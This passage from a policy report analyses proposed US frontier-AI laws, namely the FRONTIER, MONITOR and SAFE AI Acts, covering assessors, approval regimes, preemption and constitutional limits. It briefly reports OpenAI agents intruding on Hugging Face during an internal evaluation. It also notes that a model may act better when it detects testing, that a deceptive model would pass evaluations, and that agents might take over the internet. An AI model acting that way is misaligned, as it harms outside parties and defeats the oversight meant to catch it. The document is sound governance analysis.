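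| Very large frontier developer | One with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Hire a licensed assessor to judge whether its safety practices are adequate |

Companies in the higher tiers also have all the duties of the lower ones. The revenue and spending totals include affiliates, so a company can't escape a tier by moving its AI work into a subsidiary.

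A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, this official would have to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, rules for licensing assessors and criteria for deciding when a change to a model is substantial. The Under Secretary would also review every incident report from a developer. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the only basis for the post is a single line in the bill's definitions. The fees charged to developers would cover only the cost of registration, so Congress would have to fund the rest of the system.

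### What an assessor must show and what it judges

An organisation that wants a licence must submit a plan explaining which tests and methods it would use, how it would keep them up to date, how it would follow up on problems and what qualifications its staff have. The Under Secretary can grant the licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks would advise on these decisions.

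The assessor then examines the developer's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards, including those for internal use. This goes further than the audits in Illinois, which check whether a company follows its own framework. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks the bill's main strength is that it requires an adequate framework without setting technical standards that would soon be out of date.

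The definition of "adequate" is less reassuring, because safeguards pass if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and likelihood of both. Suppose an assessor expects a model to bring $300 billion in benefits but sees a 2 percent chance of a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $200 billion, so on a simple comparison the model passes. No aviation or nuclear regulator would tolerate such odds. The test also permits more danger as models become more useful, and it lets a developer's customers enjoy the benefits while other people bear the risk. A limit on the risk itself would be a better test, even if assessors could estimate the risk only roughly.

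### A year under the July bill

This example follows three hypothetical companies after all the bill's deadlines have passed. The first, Tern, is a start-up with one model just over the computing threshold. It has earned $20 million in three years and spent $400 million on AI development. In March it releases the model and publishes a report on the intended uses, the restrictions and any assessments of catastrophic risk carried out under its safety framework. But Tern is in the lowest tier, where companies don't need a framework, so it may have no assessments to report.

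If a thief copied Tern's model weights in August, the FRONTIER Act would require Tern to tell the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe the theft had happened. California's SB 53 would require a report only if the theft caused death or injury. The FRONTIER Act also covers loss of control of a model, even if no one is injured, so it would be more likely than SB 53 to cover an incident like the Hugging Face intrusion.

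Calder, with revenue of $600 million and spending of $4 billion, belongs to the middle tier. In January it renews its registration. Every three months it sends the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from using its own models. In May it loosens one of its risk thresholds and has 30 days to publish a justification. In October an outside auditor, who needs no federal licence, checks whether staff followed the framework. Neither Calder nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Calder publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days.

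Northgate has revenue of $60 billion and has spent $90 billion, so it does everything Calder does and also has a licensed assessor with access to its staff, systems and unredacted records. On 1 February the assessor reports that Northgate can't reliably monitor a model its engineers use internally. The report goes to Northgate and the Under Secretary at the same time. Northgate has 14 days to say what it will do, and the assessor then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. By 3 March Northgate must send the Under Secretary the main findings and the opinion, and publish a redacted version of the report.

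The assessor's next regular report is due within six months. If the assessor learns before then that a retrained model has invalidated its earlier conclusions, it has seven days to issue a supplementary report, and Northgate has 21 days to complete a similar exchange.

The bill sets no clear penalty if Northgate says it will do nothing about the monitoring. The company can be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an assessor, grant access or file a report, but the July text contains no explicit duty to carry out the assessor's recommendations. The Under Secretary's rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might close this gap. If they don't, the assessor must rely mainly on publicity, unless it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, which it must refer to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

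Northgate's duties would also start late. Developers would have a year to hire an assessor, starting when the first one with spare capacity is licensed. Even if the Under Secretary licensed such an assessor on the day the rules were due, the requirement would take effect about 18 months after the bill became law.

### Emergency orders

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk much as California does. Developers would not otherwise need approval to release a model.

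In an emergency, the secretary could issue a provisional order without warning, based on a preliminary judgement, but would have to serve it with written reasons for skipping the warning. The order would have to state its preliminary basis, describe the danger, set conditions for lifting the restriction and, where possible, explain how the company could fix the problem. The company could ask for a hearing within ten days and see all the information behind the order. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The secretary could then replace it with a final order for 90 days, and renew that order only after making a new finding. Each day of violation could bring a $10 million penalty, and a wilful violation could bring ten years in prison.

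These rules would have prevented much of the confusion that followed Commerce's letter to Anthropic in June, because the company would have learned in writing what was wrong. But judges could not review a provisional order, except on constitutional grounds, until the secretary had issued a final one, and a shutdown as short as Anthropic's could end before then.

The bill also makes these orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce officials would therefore be unable to use export law to restrict a model if they gave such a risk as a substantial reason. They could still use it by citing a lesser danger or a different one, such as a foreign rival copying the technology.

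### State law and the November revision

The bill began as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The draft's most contested provision would override ("preempt") state laws on AI development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers in 42 states opposed it in a letter.

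The July bill covered fewer subjects, but its override of state law had no expiry date. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or the disclosure of catastrophic risks. They could still protect children, regulate the people who use AI and decide what their own agencies buy. Saxena reports that Trahan's office said the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

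In exchange for those laws, the public would have gained a judgement on whether safeguards were adequate and a federal power to stop a dangerous model, neither of which the states provide. But the override protected every AI developer, including those below the 10²⁶ threshold. If a smaller model turned out to be dangerous, the bill would require nothing of its developer in these areas and could prevent a state from imposing its own requirements.

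The June draft also protected whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July bill dropped these protections, and Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. Employees could report an incident confidentially, but *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that nothing in the bill would stop their employer from dismissing them for it. California's protections might have survived, since they fall outside the three subjects, but most states have none for AI workers.

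On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that reverses the approach to state law. Its "floor preemption" would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal one and override weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The revision still relies on licensed assessors and lets the government block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says they are still talking.

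Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable". The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have blocked most of a law like this. The revised version would let Utah require a more demanding safety plan, but a federal 72-hour deadline would presumably replace the state's 15-day one.

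Other comparisons would be harder. If a state required reports within 24 hours but only after an injury, while the federal law allowed 72 hours and covered thefts that hurt nobody, either could be called more protective. Comparing the laws one duty at a time would preserve the stricter part of each, but who decides is an open question, according to Broadband Breakfast.

Technology companies would prefer a single set of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that most of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, while the few companies that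 build frontier models face three nearly identical state laws, so their savings from a federal override would be modest. They might still oppose the revision because it keeps their new federal duties and removes the main benefit the July bill offered them.

Neither version has passed either house. The July bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and Trahan's party will then control the House.

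### Assessors who want to please their clients

Licensed private assessors failed in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that packaged home loans into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, so a bank could show the same securities to several agencies and hire the most generous. Federal regulators gave special status to the ratings of a few recognised agencies, which brought those agencies business but did not make them careful. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, created by Congress, reported in 2011 that 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

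AI developers could shop for assessors in the same way. If five licensed assessors each have an independent 20 percent chance of using a method that would miss a particular weakness, the chance that at least one would miss it is 67 percent (1 − 0.8⁵). A developer that knows about the weakness could look for such an assessor.

The bill places better safeguards on assessors than the rating agencies faced. The Under Secretary sees each report as soon as the developer does, so the developer can't hide a bad one. The Under Secretary can also order another assessment to check the findings. An assessor must lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. A senior person at the assessor has to sign each report.

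These measures leave assessors with the main incentive to be lenient, because the developer still chooses and pays them. The July text also doesn't prohibit a developer from replacing a strict assessor. In Gujarat, auditors became more honest when factories no longer chose or paid them. A lenient assessor may also lose its licence too late, since the evidence of its leniency could be the disaster it was supposed to help prevent. The bill would be much stronger if the Under Secretary assigned assessors and paid them from a levy on developers.

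### Too few assessors

The bill requires assessors to be independent of the AI industry, which employs many of the people who know how to test frontier models. Few people do this work for outside organisations, and some of those organisations may depend too heavily on AI companies to qualify.

To help new assessors enter the market, the bill lets them subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists while remaining responsible for the whole. It also shields them from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed. Victims could sue only over death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Insurance might be impossible to buy without this shield, but the shield leaves a careless assessor with little to lose except its licence. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, would report every year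 on how many assessors exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

If only two or three organisations qualified, the Under Secretary might hesitate to revoke a licence, because the remaining assessors might have no room for new clients and the bill provides no grace period for a developer whose assessor has closed. A government team that could temporarily take over an assessment would make the threat of revocation more credible. In the worst case, no organisation with room for a client would get a licence, and the duty to hire an assessor would never begin.

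### Whether the largest companies would benefit

Rules that require expert staff often favour established companies, which can spread the cost over more sales. The three tiers largely deal with this problem. A company pays for a licensed assessor only after spending at least $10 billion in three years, or about $3.3 billion a year, so even a $10 million annual assessment would add only 0.3 percent to its yearly spending. Start-ups like Tern have few duties, and the Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years.

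But under the July bill, the Under Secretary can raise those thresholds but not lower them. That protects small companies from rules meant for large ones, but it leaves the public unprotected if a small company has a dangerous model. Chinese developers such as MiniMax and Z.ai have already shown that a company can follow the leaders while spending far less. A developer that caught up this way could remain in the lowest tier, with no safety framework and no assessor, even if its model could do everything Northgate's could. The Under Secretary should be able to move such a company up a tier based on what its model can do.

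## The MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and approval of models

Two proposals that appeared in Congress in late 2026, neither of which is law, would give the federal government more control over frontier models than the FRONTIER Act would. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would bar developers from offering an advanced model to users until an authority had approved it. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the House, would place government evaluators inside the companies and require their models to meet federal safety standards.

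### Early licensing proposals

In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licence of a company that broke safety standards. That July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that frontier models need their own rules because dangerous abilities can emerge unexpectedly, safeguards can fail after release, and copies can spread widely. They proposed safety standards and a duty to register with and report to the government, and discussed licensing as a stronger way to enforce the standards.

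Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework in September 2023 under which an independent body would have licensed companies building sophisticated general-purpose models. Their later bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would have required approval of models instead of licenses for companies. The Energy Department would have tested advanced systems, and a developer could not have sold a system until it met the bill's safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The tests were also meant to give Congress data on which to base later rules. Congress did not pass the bill.

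### How aircraft and drugs win approval

Requiring approval shifts the burden of proof from the government to the maker, who must show that a product is safe enough before it can go on the market. If a government can only block dangerous products, officials must find the danger and act in time.

American drug law has used both rules. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people, Congress required manufacturers to submit evidence that a drug was safe, but they could start selling it if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within 60 days. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly abroad, Congress required the FDA to approve a drug before it could be sold.

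The difference between requiring approval for a model and giving officials the power to block it matters most when the evidence of risk is unclear, as it was in Anthropic's tests for biological risk by February 2026. A developer that needed approval would have to wait for better evidence before releasing such a model, but if officials instead had the power to block it, the developer could release it unless they made a case against it.

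An aircraft manufacturer applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a type certificate. The agency decides which safety rules apply and adds special conditions for features the rules don't cover. The manufacturer then shows that the aircraft complies through engineering analysis, ground tests and flights, a process that typically takes five to nine years. A drug company tests a compound in the laboratory and on animals, then on gradually larger groups of people. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) weighs the drug's benefits against its risks for a particular use.

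| Stage in AI | Aircraft | Drug | Equivalent duty for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | No approval needed to design a prototype | No FDA approval needed for most laboratory research | None, unless lawmakers go beyond both models |
| Internal deployment | Experimental certificate before the prototype flies | Trial plan goes to the FDA 30 days before the first human test | Show that staff can use the model under close monitoring |
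| Public release | Type certificate for the design | Approval based on the trials | Show that the model's risks stay within the limit with its safeguards in place |
| Changes and new evidence | Approval of major design changes; the FAA can ground the fleet | Approval of major changes; the FDA can withdraw the drug | Repeat the tests after major retraining and report incidents |

The drug model fits AI better in one respect. Aircraft engineers can calculate the chance of a disaster from the failure rates of separate parts, but nobody can do this for a neural network. Regulators often approve drugs that scientists only partly understand, because they can first observe the effects on small groups. A developer could similarly release a model to a few monitored users first. The comparison fails if a model under test can harm outsiders, as OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face.

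General-purpose models also have no single intended use. The FDA approves a drug for specific conditions, and most people take drugs for their approved uses, although doctors may prescribe them for conditions the FDA never considered. Nearly every use of a chatbot would be one the regulator had not specifically approved, so the regulator would have to judge the model's broad abilities.

Changes made after approval cause problems even in aviation. Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 under an amended version of a 1967 certificate. An AI developer could likewise describe a much more capable model as an update to an approved one, so a law would need to define which changes require a new approval.

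Neither precedent supports requiring a permit to train an AI model. Nuclear power is a closer precedent, because an American company needs a construction permit before it builds a reactor. A law requiring approval for training would have to rest on the same argument, that the finished system is dangerous even if nobody sells it.

### The MONITOR Act

Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced his bill on 3 December 2026, according to his news release, which Targeted News Service carried. That autumn, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had called for a law requiring independent monitors inside every AI company. In October he blamed the weakness of voluntary promises on "too much profit motive" and a collective action problem, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. The collective action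 problem matches the race models, in which a careful company loses ground unless its rivals face the same minimum standards.

The bill would create what Hashim and colleagues call a full licensing regime for advanced models. Developers would need approval before releasing a model. Private verification organisations would do the testing, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the evaluations. Each licence would cover a model, as a type certificate covers an aircraft design, so a company denied approval for one model could keep selling its others.

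Hashim and colleagues observe that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing. Companies could be better off than they were under the export-control letter and the informal request of summer 2026, because a statute that sets criteria and deadlines can let developers know in advance whom to ask and how to appeal.

The reliance on private testers is a weakness, as it is in the FRONTIER Act, particularly if developers choose and pay the testers. An official who approves whatever a tester recommends adds no new evidence, so the regulator would need to repeat at least the most important tests.

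### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs (Democrat, California), Don Beyer (Democrat, Virginia) and Celeste Maloy (Republican, Utah) released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026 and later a discussion draft. According to their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the act would require safety frameworks and incident reports and impose civil penalties. The announcement describes the federal rules as "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could go further. Maloy said companies should "show they've done their homework" before their systems are widely used.

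Hashim and colleagues judge it the strongest of the three main bills. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal deployment and before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. This would close the two main gaps in the state laws, which concern adequate safety and internal use.

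Evaluators who work inside a company can notice things a visitor would miss, but they may come to see problems the way its staff do. Bank regulators face the same risk with the examiners they station at the largest banks. Rotating evaluators between companies every year or two would reduce this risk and let them compare the companies' practices.

The draft is also the first bill to address the speed of development directly. It would let CAISI require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight" at specified levels. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

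Each kind of limit has a weakness. A limit on inputs is fairly easy to check, because an inspector can count chips and computing time. But if each new model could use at most twice the computing of the one before, a model could use eight times as much after three generations, and better training methods could make it far more capable than the added computing alone would. A limit on capabilities addresses the danger directly, but the developer learns how capable a model is only after training it. The two would work best together, with the input limit applying before training and the capability limit determining whether staff may use the result. Since the quoted wording has companies specify the bounds, CAISI would also need the power to reject bounds that are too loose, or the limits would share the main defect of safety frameworks.

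Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face might then have had a claim against OpenAI for the July intrusion. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harms that its evaluators didn't think to test for. It can't replace approval for the largest risks, because a developer could not pay for a disaster that cost more than the company was worth.

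The commerce secretary's emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, the main duties would begin in December 2028. In September 2026, Amodei described the danger of AI agents taking over much of the internet. Even if that happened a year later than he predicted, it would still happen before the main duties began. CAISI needs time to write standards and hire evaluators, but developers could start reporting their own tests of internal models within weeks.

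### Prospects in Congress

Like the FRONTIER Act, Schiff's bill will lapse in January 2027, so he would have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both houses, but to enact the bill they will still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has "bristled at anything that could hinder the industry", but predicts that some sceptical Republicans will help.

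Voters have given both parties a reason to act. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll in which 56 percent said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The poll combined the two subjects, so it doesn't show how many of these voters cared about frontier models rather than electricity bills. The law firm considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government.

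Some Republican leaders had already discussed letting the government block models. In September 2026, Senate majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could stop a release, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Citing a Reuters report, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes the main dispute as who would run the tests. The draft would have overridden state AI laws, whereas all three later bills would leave stronger state laws in place. Whether to override state laws may therefore be a bigger obstacle to a compromise than the power to block models.

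### What the companies and advocacy groups want

The leading companies now accept compulsory testing but disagree about what should follow a bad result. OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 would require developers to have their most capable models evaluated but would not give the government a veto, a retreat from Altman's position in 2023. OpenAI would rely partly on liability for severe harms, and passing an evaluation would not give a company a general exemption. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the blueprint states this approach to liability as a single principle, and argues that the rest of the blueprint depends on turning it into a workable rule.

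Anthropic's position hardened during the autumn. In October it reportedly gave lawmakers a draft bill that would have let the Commerce Department, and effectively no other agency, stop a model. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* puts the threshold at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The risk also had to be imminent, and critics accused the company of deciding how many deaths were acceptable, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). The imminence requirement is a bigger problem than the figures, which are almost the same as those California uses to define a catastrophic risk. Officials can seldom show that a disaster is imminent when a developer has simply not tested its safeguards well enough.

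On 30 November, Amodei outlined a stricter law. Developers would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, and independent evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. The government could block models it judged unsafe, and companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes this outline as more detailed, with more explicit limits, than proposals from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a ban on superintelligent AI with Senator Bernie Sanders, replied that slower development was not enough.

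Advocates of compulsory vetting differ about who should do it. *Check Before Launch*, from the centre-left think tank Third Way, calls for verification before launch that a model has sufficient guardrails against catastrophic harm, which either CAISI or licensed private organisations could carry out. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) set out minimum conditions in a September letter to Senate leaders that Consumer Reports, Common Cause and others also signed. The letter calls for binding government standards, independent evaluation before both internal and external deployment, and for states to keep the right to go further.

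| Proposal | Who would test | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Private verification organisations | Refuse approval, which keeps the model off the market |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Set standards, block a release, require limits on growth |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI and private assessors | Require an evaluation, but not veto the release |
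| Amodei's November outline | Independent evaluators inside the company | Block a model it judges unsafe |
| ARI's minimum conditions | Independent evaluators | Set and enforce binding standards |

The SAFE AI Act best meets ARI's conditions. OpenAI's blueprint has an obvious gap, since a company could receive an alarming evaluation and go ahead anyway, trusting its lawyers to deal with the consequences.

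### No agreed test of safety

The most serious technical objection to approval is that nobody knows how to prove a frontier model safe. Good results on a finite set of tests also provide little evidence about rare failures. If a model resists n independent attempts to misuse it, a tester can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/n. After 3,000 attempts without a failure, the rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. At that rate, about 1,000 of a million similar attempts by criminals might succeed. Real attackers would also look for methods that the testers had not tried.

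Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP: "As the models are getting more powerful, it's harder to conduct oversight of them." A model that detects that it is being tested may behave better during the test than afterwards.

An approval rule can still work if it requires something narrower than proof of safety. A developer might show that a model, even with good tools and no safeguards, can't complete the main steps of a serious cyberattack. If the model can complete them, the developer would have to show that several independent safeguards protect against this use and that someone would notice if they failed. The regulator could first approve access for 1,000 monitored customers, then expand access if nothing went wrong.

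This reply is convincing for misuse, where testers can measure what a model can do. It is much weaker for a model that might deceive its developer, because a deceptive model would also behave well in a test. A regulator that accepted this would sometimes have to refuse approval without any evidence that the model was dangerous. Supporters of approval should admit this drawback, but the alternative is to let the developer, which stands to profit from a release, make the same guess about whether the model is safe.

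### CAISI's capacity

CAISI's budget of $10 million a year is far too small to carry out either bill. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that OpenAI's proposed requirement would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity", and that the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

A shortage of testers would delay releases if every model needed approval, but would let models out without a full examination if CAISI had only a power to block. Suppose developers finish 20 major models a year and CAISI can examine ten. Under an approval rule, ten models are still waiting at the end of the first year and 20 at the end of the second. If developers can release a model unless CAISI blocks it, ten models a year reach the public without a full examination. Companies would therefore have a strong reason to want the agency well funded under an approval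 rule, and much less reason under a power to block.

Funding is the easier part of the problem. The FDA charges drug companies more than $4 million to review a typical new application. If five AI developers each submitted four models a year and paid $5 million per model, the fees would total $100 million, ten times CAISI's present budget. Congress should set these fees by law so companies can't negotiate them with the agency that reviews their models.

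Hiring would take longer, since the same companies compete for the people who can run these tests. But the Institute for Security and Technology suggests that because there are only about five frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. That is a good argument for the SAFE AI Act's approach over MONITOR's, at least until private assessors have shown that they can do the work.

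### Incumbents and regulatory capture

A company that already has lawyers, testers and an approved model may welcome a rule that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. OpenAI was the best-known AI company when Altman asked for licensing in 2023, and critics suspected it of this motive.

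The cost of an application would be a minor barrier, as it would be with licensed assessors. Delay could matter more, because a newcomer with one product earns nothing while it waits, whereas an established company can still earn money from its existing models. Firm deadlines would help, and so would a high threshold that exempts models well behind the frontier, regardless of company size.

Regulatory capture is the greater danger. The FAA, which had one of the world's most respected approval systems, approved the Boeing 737 MAX after delegating much of the work to Boeing's own employees. The aircraft's software could push its nose down repeatedly because of one faulty sensor, and officials did not fully understand how the system worked. Two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

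The Boeing case is a serious warning for supporters of AI approval, because CAISI would depend on developers' expertise even more than the FAA depended on Boeing's. Still, having no approval process would not necessarily have been better. After the second crash, the FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months and made Boeing redesign the software before it carried passengers again. An AI law should therefore have the government run the decisive tests, make officials wait before joining companies they have judged, and require published reasons for each approval.

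Representative Pramila Jayapal wants to use licensing to constrain incumbent AI companies. Her National AI Charter Act, a framework she has not yet introduced as a bill, would license whole companies, much as the government charters national banks. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, renewed every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). They could not own both AI systems and the infrastructure that runs them. High-risk systems would need separate approval before release, and executives would have to certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury.

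The plan would stop large companies from using their charters to entrench themselves, but it would create another risk of capture. Companies would have a strong incentive to spend money electing the legislators who decide whether they may exist. An agency with published criteria would judge a company's safety better than Congress would by voting.

### Open-weight and foreign models

An American approval law can't stop a developer in Beijing from publishing a model's weights. If American companies must wait for approval while their customers can download a Chinese model immediately, some customers will switch. Several senators made a version of this argument in August 2026. The Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) says the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" was increasing the market's incentives to adopt Chinese open-weight models.

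The senators objected mainly to unpredictability, and they wrote in the same letter that the government can't be passive as dangerous capabilities emerge. A business can plan around a 60-day review with known criteria more easily than around a government letter that might arrive at any time. The senators' argument therefore supports a statute over the improvised controls of summer 2026, though a long or erratic approval process would have the same effect as those controls.

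Congress could also apply the rule to any model that a company offers in the United States, wherever the developer is based, as the EU does. American cloud companies would then have to refuse to host unapproved foreign models. That would protect American developers from unfair competition at home, but it would do little to stop criminals, who can run downloaded weights on their own machines.

The objection is strongest when a foreign open-weight model already has the ability that worries officials, because keeping an American model with the same ability off the market would achieve little. Where the American model is months ahead, approval can delay the danger and give defenders time to repair their systems. A regulator should take account of what is already available but also set an absolute limit on risk, because judging models only by marginal risk allows the total risk to rise gradually.

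Approval makes the most sense for American developers that publish weights, because it is officials' last chance to prevent a mistake.

### Danger before release

Hashim and colleagues describe approval under the MONITOR Act as a condition of release, so a company could presumably keep using a rejected model internally. A rule that applies at public release comes too late to prevent harm from unreleased models, such as the Hugging Face intrusion, which began in an internal evaluation.

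Drug law deals with the equivalent problem through the 30-day wait before human trials. The SAFE AI Act's tests before internal deployment would serve the same purpose. Amodei's outline adds a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days.

Such a wait could slow development considerably. If a company produces a new generation every four months and needs each one to build the next, a wait of 60 to 90 days would stretch the cycle to six or seven months. The company would then produce three or four generations in two years instead of six. Staff could probably do useful work on the successor with older models during the wait, which would make the effect smaller.

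Rules on using a model inside a company are harder to enforce than rules on selling it, because outsiders can see when a chatbot goes on the market but not which model writes the company's code. Embedded evaluators with access to computing records could check, and protected whistleblowers could report what the evaluators missed. Without either, a law controlling internal deployment would rely on companies to be truthful about their own compliance.

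### Free speech and due process

The First Amendment limits approval schemes because American courts are especially hostile to "prior restraint", a rule that stops someone from speaking before a court has found the speech unlawful. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to let the government stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. If releasing a model counts as speech, requiring approval first looks like a prior restraint.

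In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about a professor who wanted to post encryption programs online, a federal appeals court held that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court also recognised that code has a function, which the government may regulate under a less demanding test. A model's weights express much less than source code does, since nobody can learn an idea by reading billions of numbers. A law aimed at what a model can do therefore has a reasonable chance of surviving a free-speech challenge.

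The government's case for restricting a model is probably stronger for some dangers than for others. If a model breaks into a network, officials can restrict it for that action, whatever its answers contain. A model that explains how to make a pathogen does harm only through the information in its answers, so restricting it comes closer to censorship, and the government would have to justify the restriction by the severity of the harm. A federal judge accepted such an argument in 1979 and temporarily stopped a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. A content test like China's, which includes questions about the national image, would almost certainly fail in court.

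If courts treated approval as a restraint on speech, Congress could borrow the safeguards from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which struck down a state's system for licensing films. Under *Freedman*, a censor must decide within a short, fixed period and go to court to block a film, and the court must rule promptly. Applied to AI, these safeguards would require the government to justify any delay past the deadline, reversing the burden of proof in the drug model.

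The Fifth Amendment separately bars the government from depriving a company of its property or its freedom to do business without due process. Courts weigh what the company stands to lose, the risk of a mistaken decision and the public interest in acting quickly. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors shut dangerous surface mines immediately, with a hearing afterwards. An emergency order against a model could work the same way if the hearing came soon.

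Companies are also entitled to fair notice of what the law requires. A bill that told CAISI to reject "unsafe" models without defining the term would invite a lawsuit, and so would a secret benchmark. A law would be easier to defend if it made the thresholds public, kept the test questions confidential, and gave developers a right to see the evidence behind a refusal, if necessary through lawyers with security clearances. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise due process, and the Senate negotiators discussed a right to challenge a blocked release in federal court. That right would do little for a developer with a three-month lead if the case took a year, so the law should also set a deadline for the court's decision.
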